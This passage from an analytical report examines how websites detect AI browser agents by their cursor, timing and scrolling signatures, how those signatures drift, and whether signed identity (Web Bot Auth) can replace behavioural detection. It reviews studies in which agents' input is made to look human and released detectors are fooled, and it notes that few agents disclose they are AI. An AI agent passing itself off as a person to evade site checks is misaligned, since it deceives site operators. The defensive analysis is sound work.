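| Product choices | Pasting instead of typing, fixed delays between keys, coordinates that fall on a grid | A new default, a rewritten prompt, a different screenshot size |
| Automation interface | One mousemove before each click, clicks that last a millisecond or two | New defaults in a shared library, a different input route |
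| Perceive-and-act loop | Pauses for inference, scrolling in steps | Faster models, several actions per call, page code, direct interfaces |

Signatures that come from product choices are the least durable. Browser Use's wait between keys and Skyvern's 20-character limit on typing are each a single number in the code. A prompt alone can change a signature, as when Claude's extension started typing because the task included an instruction to type. These details can identify one version of one product very well, but a site should expect to relearn them after any update.

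The missing pointer path should last longer, because a button works the same whether the cursor glides to it or jumps. Many agents also share this signature because they rely on a few automation libraries or on CDP directly. A site can therefore use one rule to detect many agents, probably including some its operators have never encountered. But a new default in a popular library could remove the signature from many agents at once. A developer might also make the pointer move gradually so that the user can follow the agent's actions.

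Sometimes a change replaces one signature with another. If an agent switches from clicking at coordinates to calling an element's click() method, the page no longer gets a cursor jump, but gets an untrusted click with no mouse events before it. A detector trained only on cursor jumps would miss this pattern, even though it is at least as odd.

A screenshot-driven agent can't avoid the perceive-and-act loop, but the loop can become much faster. In the earlier example of a five-second gap, inference took 3.4 seconds. A model ten times as fast would shorten the gap to about 1.9 seconds. Even an instantaneous model would leave 1.6 seconds of waiting and screenshot handling, so the harness would then determine most of the rhythm.

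Xu and Li recorded a median of 3.2 seconds between an agent's requests to the shopping site, compared with 0.6 seconds for people and 0.4 for bots. Only one of their three agents worked from screenshots, so the figure isn't specific to screenshot-driven agents. Faster models could also close much of the gap.

Scrolling in steps depends on how much of the page each screenshot shows. In the earlier example of a 4,000-pixel page, doubling the viewport's height would cut the minimum from five scrolls to two. An agent might not need to scroll while reading if the harness captured the whole page as one tall image or provided the page's code instead of screenshots.

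Direct interfaces would change the signatures most. Xu and Li list services that agents can reach through the Model Context Protocol, including Stripe and PayPal for payments and Shopify for shopping. An agent that buys something this way may never open the shop's page, and so leave no pointer, scroll or keyboard data. The shop also has less need to detect agents there, because it built the interface for software. Agents will still have to use ordinary pages on sites that have no such interface.

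The most durable signatures aren't necessarily the most useful. Pauses will probably persist in some form for as long as agents work from screenshots, but people pause too. A missing pointer path is currently a better signal for mouse users because it is common among agents and rare among people, although it depends on software that could change.

### Drift between versions

There is little direct evidence on how quickly the signatures change. Wang and colleagues fixed the versions of the two open-source agents in their study, but they couldn't control updates to the five commercial ones. Most of the commercial agents' fingerprints changed little during the experiments.

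ChatGPT Agent was the main exception. It produced seven browser fingerprints, the most common of which accounted for 64% of its visits. Wang and colleagues think this probably reflects changes to the agent's implementation. OpenAI could also have been running several kinds of cloud machine at once, since the agent's reported operating system alternated between Linux and Mac. The data are public, so another team could help settle this by checking the dates. After an update, a new fingerprint should replace an old one, while a mix of machines would keep producing both.

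This evidence concerns the browser, and the study doesn't measure how behavior changed over time. The near-perfect behavioral score doesn't show that behavior stayed stable. If the team split the sessions at random, as is usual, the training data included visits from throughout the study. If an agent changed halfway through, the classifier could then have learned both its old and new behavior and still scored well.

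Kang and colleagues didn't test their classifier on later versions of the agents either. They expect its performance to degrade as agents change and say it will need regular updates. They may already have the data for a test, because an earlier version of their paper covered older models. Training on the recordings of the older models and testing on those of the newer ones would measure drift directly, if the pages and the recorder had stayed the same.

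More direct evidence comes from Lugoloobi and colleagues, who changed one condition at a time while identifying the model behind an agent. In one experiment on shopping tasks, they rewrote the prompt to prescribe a fixed browsing procedure:

| Classifier's training data | F1, original prompt | F1, new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.917 | 0.443 |
| New prompt | – | 0.955 |
| Both prompts | 0.889 | 0.910 |

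A new prompt therefore cut the score by more than half, even though the model and harness stayed the same. The team had changed the prompt to suppress differences between models, so a routine edit might lower the score less. However, the models were still easy to tell apart once the classifier had examples of the new behavior.

Changing the agents' timing also made the original classifier do much worse, and retraining restored most of its performance. The retrained version relied more on what the agents did, such as where they clicked and how often they followed links. Lugoloobi and colleagues also tried different software for running three open-weight models, and the scores stayed high. They didn't vary the graphics processors or server locations, both of which could affect timing on a real site.

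Retraining doesn't require much data. The classifier came close to its best performance with less than a third of the training visits, or about 50 per model on most task sets. A detection company that tracked 20 agents could collect enough data with 1,000 automated visits. A small shop probably couldn't keep collecting data and retraining for its own pages, especially since Wang and colleagues found that behavioral scores fall on unfamiliar tasks.

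The company also has to notice that an agent has changed. It could send each known agent through the same test pages every day and watch for unusual scores. This wouldn't help with private agents that the company can't run itself.

All of these results are about identifying which model or agent is visiting. A detector that only separates agents from people might tolerate more drift, because a new version can type at a different speed and still be far too fast for a person. Nobody has yet trained a detector on one generation of agents and reported how well it separates the next generation from people.

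### Human-like input

Researchers disagree about how detectable agents remain when their input is made to look human. Choudhary and colleagues report the most favorable result for defenders. Their three kinds of classifier caught every agent at all five levels of imitation they tested. They used 1,025 unmodified agent sessions, 150 with simple rule-based changes, 600 with computer-generated movement at two levels of sophistication, and 524 with replayed cursor data from real people.

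They conclude that the signal persists when the cursor's path changes. It also doesn't depend on their measure of cursor jumps. When they removed that feature from the full set, one classifier's average F1 fell only from 0.996 to 0.994, and the classifier still detected every agent.

The detection rate is less precise than Choudhary and colleagues suggest. They count 22,990 predictions without a miss and put the lower limit on detection at 99.984%, but that total counts each of 2,299 sessions ten times, once for every random split of the data. About 70% of the unmodified agent sessions were also in the training data for each split. Counting only the 1,274 sessions with altered input, once each, puts the upper limit on the miss rate at about 0.2% with 95% confidence, which is still an excellent result for this set-up.

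The experiment's scope is a bigger problem than its sample size. Every level ran through Playwright, so the experiment varied what the input looked like but not the tool that delivered it. According to the study, some of Playwright's usual event patterns remained even in the replayed sessions. These imitations were therefore incomplete, and the test can't show how well the detector would do without those patterns.

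The recordings could also have made the task easier, because the human and agent sessions came from different recorders. The replayed movements presumably went through the agents' recorder, so a classifier could have learned to recognize the recorder instead of the agent.

Xu and Li provide a little evidence from outside browser automation tools. One of their bots used a different input route and was meant to pass as a person. None of their four classifiers labeled any of its 72 test visits as human, though with so few visits the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 4%. The bot followed a script, and the classifiers had trained on the same bot doing other tasks and also used browser features, so the result is weak evidence of how a behavioral detector would handle an unfamiliar agent.

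Kang and colleagues argue that it would be hard for an agent to imitate a person. They estimate that changing the request timing or HTTP headers would take moderate effort, reproducing detailed human behavior would take relatively high effort, and changing the TLS data would take the most. They expect an incomplete imitation to leave contradictions between these layers. They didn't test any of this, and they acknowledge that their system couldn't identify an agent that imitated a person perfectly.

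The cost estimate fits some agents better than others. An agent running in a customer's own Chrome already has an ordinary browser's TLS data and headers, so the supposedly most expensive part takes no extra work. Software is also easy to copy, so although the first developer might spend months on a convincing imitation, anyone who reused the code would spend much less time.

However, Fayolle and colleagues found that features meant to hide automation often made agents easier to detect in network and browser data. Wang and colleagues saw a possible example in Skyvern, which reported New York time and the same screen size on both Mac and Linux, while their other agents on the Mac reported Los Angeles time. A site could compare the reported time zone with the visitor's network address. Such contradictions may not last, since developers can correct them once they know about them.

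Nilforushan and colleagues reported in November 2026 that released detectors can be made to classify agent sessions as human, although the timing between actions still differed. This is compatible with the 100% recall that Choudhary and colleagues found, because each result applies only to the agents, input and detectors tested. A perfect score against one family of imitations is therefore poor evidence of how a detector will perform against another.

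Timing is an uncertain fallback signal. Xu and Li consider their own timing patterns unreliable because timing is easy to alter. The retraining experiment by Lugoloobi and colleagues suggests that altered timing can still contain information, since the retrained classifier made some use of the remaining variation. But that classifier only had to tell models apart, while a site has to tell agents from people, whose pauses vary with the page, their reading speed and what is happening around them.

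For now, many agents aren't trying to pass as people. Wang and colleagues found no sign that the agents in their study actively evaded detection by default. Behavioral detection can remain useful against such agents even if it fails against an operator determined to evade it, as long as nobody treats a human-looking visit as proof that the visitor is a person.

### Are whole sessions harder to imitate?

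Elmore and Wolters give a reason to expect detection to hold up better than these results suggest. They argue that imitating a person for a full session is harder than passing a short check, and that it should also cost more to develop and maintain and fail more often at scale. They give no test results for this argument.

More data certainly helps when the difference between people and agents is small but consistent. The gain has a limit, however, because people differ from one another. For a single measurement, such as how long a click lasts, a simple model is:

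separation = D ÷ √(B² + W² ÷ n)

D is the difference between the average person and the average imitation. B is the standard deviation of people's averages, W is the standard deviation of one person's clicks, and n is the number of clicks. The model assumes bell-shaped distributions, independent clicks, and imitations that vary as much as people do.

Suppose D is 20 milliseconds, B is 20 and W is 30. These values are illustrative. If the detector puts its threshold halfway between the two averages, it makes these errors:

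| Clicks | Separation | People and imitations misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 39% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 34% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 32% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 31% |

Nearly all the improvement comes in the first 20 clicks. The remaining errors come from people who naturally click like the imitation and imitations that happen to click like an average person, so another thousand clicks would hardly help.

A long session is more useful if it supplies different kinds of evidence. Four independent measurements, each with a separation of 1, would give a combined separation of 2 and reduce errors to about 16%. Real measurements overlap, so four would usually add less. Precursor attempts to combine different kinds of evidence by comparing signals such as pointer activity and page visibility.

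The argument that imitating a person gets harder over a longer session seems stronger for scripts than for AI agents. A script's author has to plan a believable route through the site, whereas a screenshot-driven agent already adapts to the page to finish its task. The main thing the agent lacks is human-like pointer and keyboard input, which the harness can generate the same way for the hundredth click as for the first. A longer session gives the site more chances to find a flaw in that input, but it doesn't necessarily make each click harder to imitate.

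Agents may also give the site less to examine as they improve. A faster agent that returns several actions per call can finish the same purchase with fewer screenshots and pauses, and perhaps with less scrolling.

To test this properly, researchers would give people and agents the same tasks, include agents with human-like input, and keep some of those agents out of the detector's training data. They would set one false alarm rate for whole visits, such as 0.1%, and measure how many agents the detector caught after 1, 5, 20 and 100 actions. If Elmore and Wolters are right, the detection rate for human-like agents should keep rising well beyond the number of actions in a login check.

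The researchers could also shuffle the actions within each visit and run the detector again. If it did just as well, it would be relying on the amount of data and not on how behavior develops over a session. Either kind of detector could be useful to a site, but only one that relies on how behavior develops would support the claim that consistency over time is hard to fake.

### Signed identity

An agent that identifies itself reliably doesn't need to be recognized from its cursor. Web Bot Auth, the signing scheme that OpenAI's cloud browser uses, works like this:

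1. The agent's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one.
2. The operator's software uses the private key to sign selected parts of each request. These normally include the site's name and an expiry time, so nobody can reuse the signature elsewhere or for long.
3. The website, or a security service in front of it, looks up the public key and checks the signature.
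4. If the signature is valid, the site knows which operator sent the request and can apply its own rules.

Unlike behavioral detection, this works on the first request, before the visitor has clicked anything. It doesn't depend on the model's speed or the harness's typing method, so a product update needn't affect it. It creates no false alarms for people who use a keyboard or voice control, since it doesn't analyze their movements.

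Signing requests would also expose impostors. Cequence reported an attack on an online marketplace in which false visits imitated a genuine agent. If that agent had signed all its requests, the marketplace could have rejected the false visits immediately.

A valid signature identifies the operator but doesn't show that the visit is harmless or that the user approved a particular purchase. Xu and Li point out that it also doesn't prove a language model took part, because an ordinary script can use an authenticated identity. They tested an additional check in which the visitor reads a report of roughly 800 words and answers a question about it. Eight language models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 21% and 4% for two simple scripts. However, a client could use a model to answer the question and a script for everything else.

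Few agents signed their requests at the start of 2026. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, found that only ChatGPT Agent did. For 21 of the 30, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Wang and colleagues note that Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern didn't take part in Web Bot Auth, and that participating agents can choose when to sign.

The Web Bot Auth protocol is also unfinished. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for handling consent and payment when agents use websites, cites it as an Internet-Draft, a working document that can still change. The general format for signing web requests is already a published standard.

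Signing requests is harder for local agents than for cloud agents, because with cloud agents the company controls the machine that sends the requests. If a company put the same private key in every copy of a browser extension, any user could extract it and sign requests from other software. The company could instead keep the key on its own servers, but the extension would then have to contact those servers to sign each request.

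Operators also need a reason to sign. Cloudflare's free controls blocked Manus, probably because it identified itself. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) argues that declaring itself puts an agent at a disadvantage until it can prove what it is. Proof would stop others from using an agent's name, but sites could still block the agent or show it different content. If sites treat signed agents worse than unsigned ones, even a well-meaning company may prefer not to sign.

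Sites could make signing worthwhile by giving signed agents access that they deny to unknown automation. Behavioral detection would then matter mainly for unsigned agents, including malicious ones, those from small projects that hadn't adopted signing, and many that run in users' own browsers.

Those agents could be harder to detect accurately, partly because they would be rarer. In the earlier example of a shop with 1,000 agents among 100,000 visits, suppose 900 of the agents start signing. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the share of correct flags would fall from 91% to 50%. The detector may also catch fewer of the remaining agents, because operators who want to hide have the least reason to sign.
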